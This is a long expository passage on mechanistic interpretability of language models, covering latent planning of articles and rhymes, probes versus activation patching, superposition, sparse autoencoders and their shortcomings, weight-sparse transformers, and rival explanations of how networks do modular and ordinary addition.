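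Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 458 descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct article was "a" for 353 of them, so they scored the two articles separately, because a model could get 77 per cent right by always writing "a". All five models were right more than 80 per cent of the time when "a" was correct. The two smallest models never wrote "an", the middle two sometimes did, and only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it.

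To see how the largest model chose, they used a sparse dictionary, a tool that re-expresses activations as a small number of active directions that people can try to label. Before the model wrote "an", they found active features for "accountant". (A feature is a property that a network represents.) These activated other features that raised the probability of "an". The researchers then intervened in two ways:

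- Where a model had chosen the right article, they set the features for the planned noun to zero. This made "an" less probable where "an" was correct.
- Where a model had chosen wrongly, they multiplied those features by five. This greatly improved the results where "an" was correct. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not.

Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct. This makes sense if "a" is the default and the model needs information about the noun only to override it. GPT-4 showed a similar bias towards common answers when it decoded "owl" as "own".

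Two simpler explanations remained. The vector for "accountant" might raise the score of "an" directly, but when Hanna and Ameisen changed the noun's features while holding all the other features fixed, the effect became much weaker. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word. That is less plausible for another of their tests, in which five dogs are present, four leave, and the model has to continue "Now there" with "is 1". Smaller models could work out that one dog was left but didn't use this properly to choose the verb, and wrote "there are 1 dog".

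These are real cases of latent planning, but the planned word comes right after the word that prepares for it. A similar test with Spanish articles was less successful, so the ability doesn't extend to every case of this kind.

### Rhymes without much preparation

A model can plan further ahead in a couplet, because the rhyming word comes at the end of a line. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines, and the largest model produced a full rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. For example, it followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

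The sparse dictionary suggested that the rhyme had little effect on how the model wrote most of the second line. Near the end of the line, features that indicate an approaching line ending became active. Attention then carried the rhyming sound from the end of the first line, which raised the probability of words like "laid".

The researchers tested this by suppressing the model's representation of the sound at the end of the first line and adding that of another sound. The largest models then produced the new rhyme in up to about 40 per cent of cases, so the representation does affect the final word. The intervention also changed some earlier words in the second line. To test for backward planning, in which the model chooses earlier words to lead up to the rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original second line and the altered one. They then had the model complete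 each line with the new sound still added. It was equally likely to produce the new rhyme after either line, so the changed words had not made that rhyme more likely.

The researchers found a few signs of planning over shorter distances. Some features for a particular word, such as "night", became active before a phrase containing it, such as "in the night". When the researchers activated such features during simple children's stories, larger models sometimes wrote a whole suitable phrase. But such features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

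Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning backwards is hard to learn and that training does little to encourage it. If a model fails to predict "an" during training, it still receives the correct "an" before predicting the next word. This resembles the path puzzles that Bachmann and Nagarajan studied, where the correct earlier tokens let a network avoid working backwards from the goal. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, so it might gain more from planning, but Hanna and Ameisen didn't test this.

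### Readable but not used

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used both probes and interventions to test how 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families plan rhymes. Probes alone could have given a much more favourable impression of this planning. Ma and Rui trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 more. Each probe predicted the rhyming word at the end of the second line from the activations at one position.

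In the largest model of each family, the probe did well at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. It did much worse one token later, at the first word of that line, so being near the end of the first line doesn't fully explain its success at the line break. The rhyming word was about eight tokens away on average, and in ordinary text, probes that looked that far ahead did no better than guessing common words.

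Ma and Rui used patching to test whether all three models choose their rhyme at the line break. They took a line that ended in "fright" and a matching line that ended in "fear", and copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run at a single position. They checked whether the second line then rhymed with "fear". After one successful patch, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the new rhyme appeared when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, over five pairs of lines with 20 attempts each.

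| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used what the probe had found at the line break. When Ma and Rui replaced the activations there at a single layer, the rate of the new rhyme reached 0.63, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.48 to 0.78. Around layer 30, replacing the activations at the rhyme word stopped working and replacing them at the line break began to work, so the information about the rhyme had moved. They traced most of this transfer to five attention heads, the units that carry out attention in parallel within a layer. The other models kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line while they wrote the second.

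A probe can succeed where patching fails. Suppose a network's vector at the line break has only two numbers. The first is 1 whenever the line ends in "-ight", because attention copied this from the last word, but the output depends only on the second. A probe can read the rhyme from the first number, yet changing that number doesn't change what the model writes. In a real network, a probe's success shows that attention has gathered the information at that position, but not that any later step reads it from there.

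Some things are also easy to decode because they are easy to predict. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can predict the number it will write five steps later, although the model only has to add 2 each time. Another problem is that a probe can sometimes find the answer by elimination. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tests whether activations reveal which of the paths a model did not choose could have continued. In one version of the experiment, a probe could identify the chosen path and rule it out. After Sion removed this clue, the probe was right 52.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.18). But as Sion says, a probe's failure doesn't prove that the information is absent, since another probe might find it.

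Patching also has limits. It shows that inserting information at a certain place can change the output, but Ma and Rui acknowledge that this might overstate how much the model relies on that place in an ordinary run. The sample was also small, with five pairs of lines, and the success rates at Gemma's best layer ranged from 40 to 90 per cent between pairs. Ma and Rui measured only whether the second line ended in the new rhyme, not whether its earlier words prepared for it, so their result is evidence of forward planning but leaves open whether Gemma also plans backward.

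### One token at a time

In the tests with "a" and "an", the largest Qwen-3 model output only a probability for the next token, but a representation of the following noun helped determine that probability, and removing the representation changed it. This result refutes the common argument that language models must think one token at a time because they write one token at a time, whether or not "think" is the right word for what they do.

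Critics of the conditional-probability view ask for testable higher-level explanations, and one example is that the model wrote "an" because it represented "accountant". This explanation is testable because it predicts what will happen if someone removes the representation. Supporters of the view can correctly answer that it describes how a network computes a conditional probability, but then they can't also hold that the probability is all there is to describe.

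We can't infer from a good couplet that a model planned it, or from good directions that a model has a map. Llama-3.1-70B rhymes without using the line break, and a taxi model can produce valid routes from an incoherent map. Planning in the Qwen-3 models increased with size, so today's largest models may do more of it. But size alone is a poor guide, since Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B and showed no sign of the transfer seen in Gemma. To find out whether a particular model uses a map or plan for a task, someone has to change the supposed map or plan and see whether the output changes with it.

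## Why neurons and directions do not line up with concepts

Nanda and colleagues changed one disc in the Othello network by adding a vector that altered many numbers at once. Networks would be much easier to read if each number in their activations stood for one thing, such as one square of the board. A few numbers come close to this, including some neurons. A neuron is a number that a network computes by applying a simple rule, such as replacing negatives with zero, to a weighted sum. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons that researchers found in recurrent networks in 2015 and 2016, which tracked quotation marks, brackets and negation. But most of the numbers inside a language model don't each stand for one thing, and there is a mathematical reason why those in the residual stream don't have to.

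### Rotating the residual stream

Suppose the running vector has only two numbers, 3 and 1, and a later layer reads it with the weights 2 and 1, giving 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. If we rotate the vector by 45 degrees, its numbers become about 1.41 and 2.83. If we rotate the weights by 45 degrees too, they become about 0.71 and 2.12, and the result is still 7. The same is true for any rotation applied to both, because the result depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them, which the rotation doesn't change.

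We can do the same to a whole transformer. First we rotate the table of token vectors and the output of every matrix that writes to the residual stream, so that the running vector x becomes Rx, where R is the rotation. Then we undo the rotation inside every matrix A that reads from the stream, by replacing A with AR⁻¹. Each reading stays the same:

AR⁻¹ × Rx = Ax

The attention weights, feed-forward neurons and final probabilities therefore stay the same too, although nearly every number in the residual stream has changed. If one coordinate recorded whether the subject of a sentence was plural, the rotation could spread that information across all of them. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that nothing in the essential computation favours one set of coordinates over another. A single coordinate therefore needn't mean anything. Directions are better candidates for carrying meaning,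 because they rotate together with the vectors.

In many transformers, one has to merge parts of the rescaling step into the neighbouring matrices before rotating the running vector. Dividing by the vector's length causes no trouble, since a rotation preserves length, but many designs also multiply each coordinate by its own learned number, and some subtract the average of all the coordinates. Training is another complication, because the usual algorithms adjust each parameter according to its own history and so treat the coordinates separately. Some coordinates of trained models do become unusually large.

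We can't freely rotate the neurons inside a feed-forward step, because the network applies a rule, such as replacing negatives with zero, to each neuron separately. Applying this rule to (1, −1) gives (1, 0), which a 45-degree rotation turns into (0.71, 0.71). If we rotate first, we get (1.41, 0), which the rule leaves unchanged. A neuron is therefore more likely than a coordinate of the residual stream to stand for one concept.

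### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Gurnee and colleagues looked for more than a hundred properties in the Pythia family of language models. In the middle layers, some single neurons detected French text. Removing one of them raised the loss by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 per cent in a model with 6.9 billion. In the early layers, neurons that responded to a compound word also responded to unrelated phrases. No single neuron identified a compound word by itself, but the summed activations of three neurons identified one such word almost perfectly.

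Polysemantic neurons can arise because a network stores its features along perpendicular directions that lie at an angle to the neurons. They can also arise during training when two features start out on the same neuron by chance and stay there, even though the network has neurons to spare. The most discussed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model.

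Superposition assumes that features combine by addition:

activation ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Each w is the direction of one feature, and each f is that feature's strength. The vector for a French sentence about a dog would include some of both the "French" and "dog" directions. A layer measures the strength of "French" by taking the dot product of the vector and the "French" direction, as attention does with a query and a key. If the two directions are perpendicular, "dog" adds nothing to the result.

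This is a version of the linear representation hypothesis. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) states the hypothesis as networks organising their activations so that weighted sums can extract meaningful features. Shi and colleagues distinguish the weak claim that some concepts are represented this way from the strong claim that all of them are. Superposition requires only the weak claim.

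### How many directions fit

A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions that are all perpendicular to each other. It has room for many more if they need only be nearly perpendicular. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are the same. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096 = 1/64, or 0.016, in one direction or the other. Much larger cosines are extremely rare. In n dimensions,

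P(|cosine| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−nε²/2)

For 4,096 dimensions and a cosine limit of 0.1 (an angle of 84 degrees), this probability is less than 3 in a billion. A set of N directions has slightly fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that exceed the limit is below N² exp(−nε²/2). If N is at most exp(nε²/4), this expected number is below 1, so some random sets must contain no such pair. This allows exp(10.24), or about 28,000, directions with a limit of 0.1, and exp(40.96), or about 6 × 10¹⁷, with a limit of 0.2 (78 degrees). At the 0.1 limit, a random set of 28,000 directions could still contain a pair that exceeds it, but a random set of 14,000 has at least a 75% chance of containing none.

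Small overlaps can still add up to large errors. If ten active features of strength 1 each overlap by 0.1 with an absent feature, all with the same sign, the absent feature reads as 1, as if it were fully present. Usually the overlaps have different signs and largely cancel. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a hundred active features of strength 1 typically cause an error of about √(100/4,096) ≈ 0.16, and a thousand cause an error of about 0.49.

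How many features a network can use therefore depends heavily on how many are active at the same time. Shi and colleagues report a proof that a layer needs a width that grows nearly as the square of k to read every combination of k active features accurately with fixed weighted sums. A method that searches for the few features that best explain the vector works with a width roughly proportional to k. In both cases, the width grows only logarithmically with the total number of features.

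A model with 4,096 dimensions does not have 6 × 10¹⁷ concepts. It can store far more features than it can compute, because computing each one takes parameters. In 2024, Adler and Shavit proved that, for certain families of logical tasks, the number of features a network of fixed depth and precision can compute grows no faster than n²/log n, where n is the network's width. For a width of 4,096, n² is about 17 million.

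### Three features in a plane

We can work through a small case of superposition by hand. Place three directions at 120 degrees to each other in a plane, so that each pair has a cosine of −0.5:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

A network can store the features by multiplying each direction by the strength of its feature and adding the results. To read them back, it takes the dot product of the stored vector with each direction and applies a rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

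| Strengths stored | Vector in the plane | Readings | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is active, the interference is negative and the rectifier removes all of it. When two are active, the readout recovers the right features but at half their strength. A more sophisticated readout could do better, because (1, 1, 0) is the only way to produce that vector without using all three features. When all three are equally active, the vector is the same as when none is active, so no readout can recover them.

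This can increase or reduce the error, depending on how often features are active together. In an even smaller example from Shi and colleagues, a network must store two features in one number. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The network could store the first feature and ignore the second, which gives an average squared error of p. Or it could store the first minus the second, and read positive numbers as the first feature and negative numbers as the second. It is then wrong only when both are active, which gives an average squared error of 2p². Sharing the number this way reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002 if each feature is active 1 per cent of the time, but increases it from 0.6 to 0.72 if each is active 60 per cent of the time.

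In this example, without a rectifier, the best weighted sum explains only half of the variation in each feature, however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore do badly on information that a network could extract with one extra step.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list through a rectifier. When the features were often active, the networks generally gave each of the most important ones its own dimension and dropped the rest. When the features were active less often, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions, arranging them in opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. By the researchers' measure, each feature in a triangle has 1 ÷ (1 + ¼ + ¼), or two thirds,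 of a dimension, so the three together take up the plane's two dimensions.

### Is there superposition in real models?

The final matrix of a language model has a direction for every token, and these directions must overlap if there are more tokens than dimensions. For example, a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 perpendicular directions. Liu and colleagues (2025) treated tokens as features and predicted from the geometry of overlapping directions that part of a model's loss should fall in proportion to 1 ÷ width. Shi and colleagues report that open language models fitted this prediction well, with an exponent on width of 0.91 instead of 1. But Liu and colleagues examined only the final matrix, and other explanations might predict a similar curve.

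The evidence for earlier layers is less direct. The neurons that jointly identified a compound word are what one would expect from superposition, but Gurnee and colleagues didn't try to show that the layer held more features than neurons. To show that, they would need to know what the features are, and researchers have to infer features from the same activations. Researchers have established that many neurons are polysemantic and that weighted sums can read many properties, but they still don't know how many features a trained layer holds.

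### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features lie along directions that don't match the neurons, one may still be able to recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, fairly simple network that tries to do this by learning a sparse dictionary. It works as follows:

1. **Collecting.** Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text, often hundreds of millions of tokens, and record the activations h at one layer.
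2. **Encoding.** For each dictionary entry, the autoencoder takes a weighted sum of the activation, adds a learned number and applies a rectifier. The result is the entry's activity. In symbols, z = ReLU(Uh + b).
3. **Enforcing sparsity.** A penalty on the total activity makes most entries zero for any given token. Some designs keep only a fixed number of the largest entries instead.
4. **Reconstructing.** Each entry has its own direction. The autoencoder multiplies each direction by its entry's activity and adds the results and a constant vector, so the reconstruction is ĥ = Dz + c.
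5. **Training.** The algorithm adjusts all these numbers to reduce the loss, ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣz, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
6. **Labelling.** A person or another language model reads the passages on which an entry is most active and guesses what they have in common.

Suppose the activation is (0.9, 0.1) and the dictionary consists of the three directions at 120 degrees. The encoder's weighted sums are 0.9, −0.36 and −0.54. If the encoder adds a learned number of −0.1 to each sum, the rectifier outputs activities of 0.8, 0 and 0, and the reconstruction is (0.8, 0). Its squared error is 0.02. With λ = 0.2 the penalty is 0.16, so the total loss is 0.18. An activity of 0.9 would give a more accurate reconstruction but a higher loss, 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19. The penalty therefore makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of a feature even when it has found the right direction. Later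 designs avoid this by determining which entries are active separately from estimating how strong they are.

Labels also need testing, because people easily find patterns in a handful of passages. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the passages with the highest readings looked coherent about as often for random directions as for trained neurons. A common test is to give a language model only the label and have it predict where the entry will be active in other text.

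A transcoder is built almost like a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the output of a feed-forward step from its input, so it can replace the step's computation. An entry in one layer can contribute directly to an entry in a later layer. The contribution is the earlier entry's activity times the dot product of the direction the earlier entry writes and the direction the later entry reads. If the activity is 2 and the dot product is 0.3, the contribution is 0.6. The dot product is the same for every input, so researchers can calculate it once from the weights. These calculations describe the original model only as well as the transcoder imitates it, and they take the attention weights as given.

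### What large dictionaries found

The largest dictionaries have millions of entries. OpenAI trained one with 16 million entries on activations from GPT-4. Anthropic trained one with 34 million on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12 million of those entries were ever active. One of Anthropic's best-known entries was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of the bridge. When the researchers greatly increased that entry's activity, Claude described itself as the bridge.

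Describing a computation can also take fewer dictionary entries than neurons. Marks and colleagues studied how a Pythia model with 70 million parameters makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 dictionary entries explained most of the behaviour, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. But the circuits the researchers interpreted were smaller and reproduced much less of the behaviour. Removing the part of the activations that the dictionaries did not reconstruct also severely disrupted the model.

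Board games allow a stricter test, because we know what the network ought to represent. Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries on a network that had learned chess from lists of moves, then tried to rebuild the board from the dictionary entries. The best dictionaries scored 0.85 out of 1, compared with 0.98 for linear probes and 0.01 for dictionaries trained on a random network. The dictionaries captured much of the information about the board without being trained on board labels, but they missed some that the probes recovered.

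### Splitting and absorption

We can't count a model's concepts by counting the entries of a dictionary. A larger dictionary often splits one entry into several narrower ones, and this split doesn't have to reflect anything in the model. Makelov and colleagues generated artificial data with only two true features, and a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 entries had a lower loss on it than the best dictionary with two. The researchers who released Gemma Scope, a collection of over 400 dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, warn that 30 million entries wouldn't establish that there are 30 million features.

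The sparsity penalty also causes a problem called absorption. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" along two perpendicular directions, and the dictionary has an entry for each. On the word "short", both entries would be active at strength 1, for a penalty of 2 (leaving out λ). Training can reduce the penalty to 1 by adding the "starts with S" direction to the entry for "short" and leaving the general entry at zero on that word. The reconstruction is just as accurate. If every direction must have length 1, the combined entry needs an activity of about 1.41, which is still a lower penalty than 2.

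Chanin and colleagues found a case of this in Gemma-2-2B. One entry was active on words starting with S but stayed at zero for "short", and a separate entry for "short" carried the information about its first letter. Removing the "short" entry lowered the score for the correct letter, relative to other letters, by more than 6, while removing any other entry changed it by less than 0.5. Someone who read only the passages where the first entry was active would miss such exceptions and think it reliably detected words starting with S.

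A newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on its own. This makes a narrow entry less likely to activate in place of a general one. The design lowered the absorption rate for first letters from 0.49 to 0.05, but it explained two percentage points less of the variation in the activations.

### What dictionaries leave out

Even very large dictionaries reconstruct activations imperfectly. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 per cent of the variation. For dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted this formula:

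unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of entries)^(−0.317)

By this formula, increasing the dictionary from 16,000 to a million entries reduces the unexplained share from 31 to 22 per cent, and adding more entries never brings it below 18.6 per cent. This limit is extrapolated, not proven, and applies to one kind of dictionary on one model.

The part of a model's activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct can matter more than its size suggests. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2025) replaced the activations of a 3-billion-parameter model with an autoencoder's reconstructions. This changed the output probabilities about three times as much as random errors of the same size did. Claflin suggests that ordinary dictionaries miss how features combine. For example, "surprise" means something different with "birthday" than with "diagnosis". The idea is plausible, but the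 experiment gives it little support. When Claflin trained a second network to correct the errors, weighted sums of existing dictionary entries accounted for 95.5 per cent of the correction, and combinations of entries accounted for only 4.5 per cent.

A dictionary can also contain entries for things that hardly affect the model's output. The loss penalises an autoencoder for failing to reconstruct any large variation in the activations, whether or not that variation affects the output. In one model, Braun and colleagues found that an ordinary autoencoder used 593 entries for a single direction that varied a lot. Changing this direction at positions after the first token made almost no difference to the output. An autoencoder that was also trained to preserve the model's behaviour used only two entries for it.

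With transcoders, researchers can measure how much of the input's influence on the output passes only through dictionary entries. In an 18-layer model studied at Anthropic, this share was 61 per cent for a transcoder whose entries could write to several layers, and 37 per cent for separate transcoders in each layer. Anthropic's researchers used a similar method on Claude 3.5 Haiku and judged that it gave them satisfying insight into the model's behaviour for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

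### Different seeds, weak baselines

Two dictionaries trained on the same activations can contain different entries if they start from different random numbers. Shi and colleagues report that some studies nonetheless find stable subspaces. If we turn the three directions at 120 degrees by 20 degrees within their plane, they still cover the same plane. The plane might then be something real in the network, while the choice of directions within it depends partly on the random numbers. If so, we would learn less about the network from a label on one entry than it seems.

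Researchers can check whether a dictionary has found the true directions by using artificial data, where those directions are known. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and trained dictionaries with 3,200 entries. Two popular designs explained about two thirds of the variation but closely matched only 3 of the true directions. Another design, which keeps a fixed number of entries active, recovered 99.9 per cent of them, so the choice of design can matter a great deal. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary has found the right features.

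Two studies in 2025 also found that dictionaries did badly against simpler methods. Wu and colleagues found that they weren't competitive with prompting, fine-tuning, probes and other baselines for detecting concepts and steering models. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether dictionary entries make better inputs for a classifier than raw activations, in conditions where they seemed most likely to help, such as scarce data or wrong labels. Ordinary logistic regression on the raw activations did better on average in every condition.

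These results are a good reason to use a probe when one already knows what to look for and has labelled examples. They are weaker evidence on whether a dictionary can help someone find a property that nobody thought to look for. Another result from Korznikov and colleagues is more worrying for that use. They trained dictionaries while keeping either the directions or the encoder weights at or near their random starting values. These dictionaries scored 0.87 on the usual test of labels, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. Other tests, such as whether changing a few entries controls how a model completes a particular kind of sentence, do distinguish the two kinds.

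### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some concepts don't fit on a single direction. If a network stored the days of the week along a line from Monday to Sunday, Sunday and Monday would be the farthest apart even though they are neighbours. If it stored them on a circle, about 51 degrees apart, "three days later" would be the same rotation from any day. Engels and colleagues found circles of this kind for days and months, each in a plane within the activations. Replacing the part of the activation in that plane changed the model's answers to simple calendar questions. Some researchers dispute that each circle is a single two-dimensional feature, because a circle can also appear when a network compresses several related one-dimensional features.

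It can be useful for a network to represent even a simple quantity, such as a year, along a curve. Suppose it represents 1950, 1985 and 2020 as points on a straight line. Any weighted sum of the coordinates rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant along that line, so none can be highest for 1985. If the network bends the line into a half circle, the points might be (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The first coordinate still puts the years in order, and the second is highest for 1985. Later layers can read both with weighted sums.

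Modell found a curve with this property in Llama 2-7B, using the names of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. Modell's method searches for the functions of the year that a weighted sum of the activations can predict best, rather than training a probe to predict the year itself. The functions it found roughly separated the decades. A similar analysis of 17,381 places in the United States found functions that picked out many individual states. Moving the activations along the time curve influenced which release year the model wrote, so the model uses at least some of this information.

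As Modell points out, these curves are compatible with the linear representation hypothesis and with superposition, because weighted sums can still read them and several curves can add together in the same space. They are exceptions to the narrower idea that each concept has one direction. A sparse dictionary has to cover such a curve with many separate entries, as with the curve Claude uses for line breaks. Each entry might have a reasonable label, such as "around 1970", but the dictionary doesn't show that the entries together form a scale.

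### Training networks to be readable

Researchers can try to train networks that are easier to read, instead of translating finished ones. Levine lists this as one way mathematicians could contribute to AI safety. Barez and colleagues group the main methods by whether they make features, weights or attention sparse.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which made it harder for the network to spread a concept over many neurons. To find out how a model did a simple task, they removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance.

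One task was to close a piece of text in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit was small enough to describe in full: one neuron detected quotation marks, and another distinguished single from double ones. An attention head used the quote detector to find the opening mark and copied its type to the current position, where the model wrote the matching mark. On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss.

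Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. At a given network size, making the weights sparser made predictions worse. Larger networks improved this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping them readable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights, a tiny number by current standards.

Sparsity doesn't always make a network worse, however. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Kong and colleagues, who split neurons into several with fewer connections each, without changing the number of non-zero weights. On logical tasks, the networks became less polysemantic and more accurate. But splitting the neurons at random worked nearly as well, so the gain may have come mostly from having more neurons.

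Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. Changing a readable neuron in the sparse model could produce a corresponding change in the dense model, although the results are preliminary.

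## Why several explanations can fit the same network

Researchers can agree on the readable neurons or directions in a network and still disagree about which calculation they carry out, and more than one explanation may pass the usual tests. Addition is a good example because we know the correct answers and several teams have published accounts of how networks compute them.

### Adding by rotation

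On a clock face, 10 + 3 = 1, because the hours start again after 12. Mathematicians call this modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 in this way, with sums starting again from 0 at 113. The network saw 30 per cent of the possible pairs in training. It first memorised those pairs and only much later became nearly perfect on the rest.

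According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network treats numbers as angles:

1. It represents each number by the cosine and sine of an angle.
2. It combines these to get the cosine and sine of the sum of the two angles, using the identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
3. For the angle C of each possible answer, it computes cos(A + B − C), which is highest for the right answer.

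On a clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. Their cosines are 0.5 and 0, and their sines are −0.87 and 1. The angle-addition identities give a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5 for the sum, which puts it at 30 degrees, the position of 1.

With 113 numbers on a single circle, the right answer would score only slightly higher than its neighbours, 1 compared with 0.998. The network uses five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. On one of them, adding 1 means moving 41/113 of the way round. If the scores from the five circles were added with equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the next number about −2.

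The evidence for the circles is strong. When the researchers removed these five frequencies, the network did no better than chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. Later disputes have mostly been about how the network combines the two angles.

### Clock or pizza?

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this method the clock algorithm. They trained similar networks on numbers that wrap round at 59 and reported that some used a different method, the pizza algorithm. These networks find the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle instead of adding the angles. On a clock face, the midpoints for 12 and 1, for 10 and 3, and for 6 and 7 all lie on one line through the centre, and all three pairs add up to 1. A network can therefore get the answer by finding the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines look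 like slices of a pizza.

The pizza method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The clock algorithm doesn't have this problem. Zhong and colleagues tested for the weakness by keeping only one circle in each network. A network with fixed, uniform attention then failed completely at certain distances between the two numbers, while the accuracy of a standard transformer didn't depend on the distance. The pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the uniform-attention network's scores, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula.

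In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute that the standard transformer uses the clock algorithm. They examined hundreds of trained networks and two that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both designs, the input to each feed-forward neuron was roughly the cosine of one number's angle plus the cosine of the other's, with both angles shifted by the same amount. Together, such neurons contain only the information in the midpoint, as the pizza algorithm requires. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice".

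The two teams make incompatible claims about the same step in the same networks. The later team examined the neurons' inputs directly and covered many more networks, which favours its account of that step. But the two designs still behaved differently when Zhong and colleagues reduced them to one circle, so anyone who says they use the same algorithm has to explain that difference.

A more general description can also cover both the clock and the pizza, which avoids having to choose between them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats both as versions of a method that resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, suppose a whole number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. Thirteen numbers meet the first condition and seven meet the second,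 but only 10 meets both. In the networks, each circle similarly raises the scores of a group of answers, and the right answer is the one whose score all the circles raise.

At this level, the clock and pizza algorithms are compatible, just as two programs can use the same search method with different data structures. The more general description also predicts less. For example, it doesn't imply that numbers on opposite sides of a circle will be hard for the network to handle.

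### Heuristics and helices

These networks did only modular addition. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models that had learned ordinary arithmetic from general text, including GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B. In Llama 3 8B, attention copies the numbers and the operator to the final position, where the middle and late feed-forward layers raise the score of the right answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent of each layer's neurons, were enough to reproduce most of this behaviour.

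Most of these neurons seem to follow simple rules. In the problem 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180. Other neurons respond to properties of a single number, such as whether it is even. Each rule contributes a little, and together they give 158 the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", an unordered collection of rules of thumb rather than a general algorithm or a table of memorised sums. When they removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems.

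Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave a different account of how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and a newer 8-billion-parameter Llama add. They found that the models represent numbers on a generalised helix, combining a line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The numbers 37 and 47 are at the same point on the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, but at different points along the line. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the models combine the helices for two numbers into a helix for their sum. In GPT-J, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 mostly build this helix, and layers 19 to 27 mostly read the answer from it.

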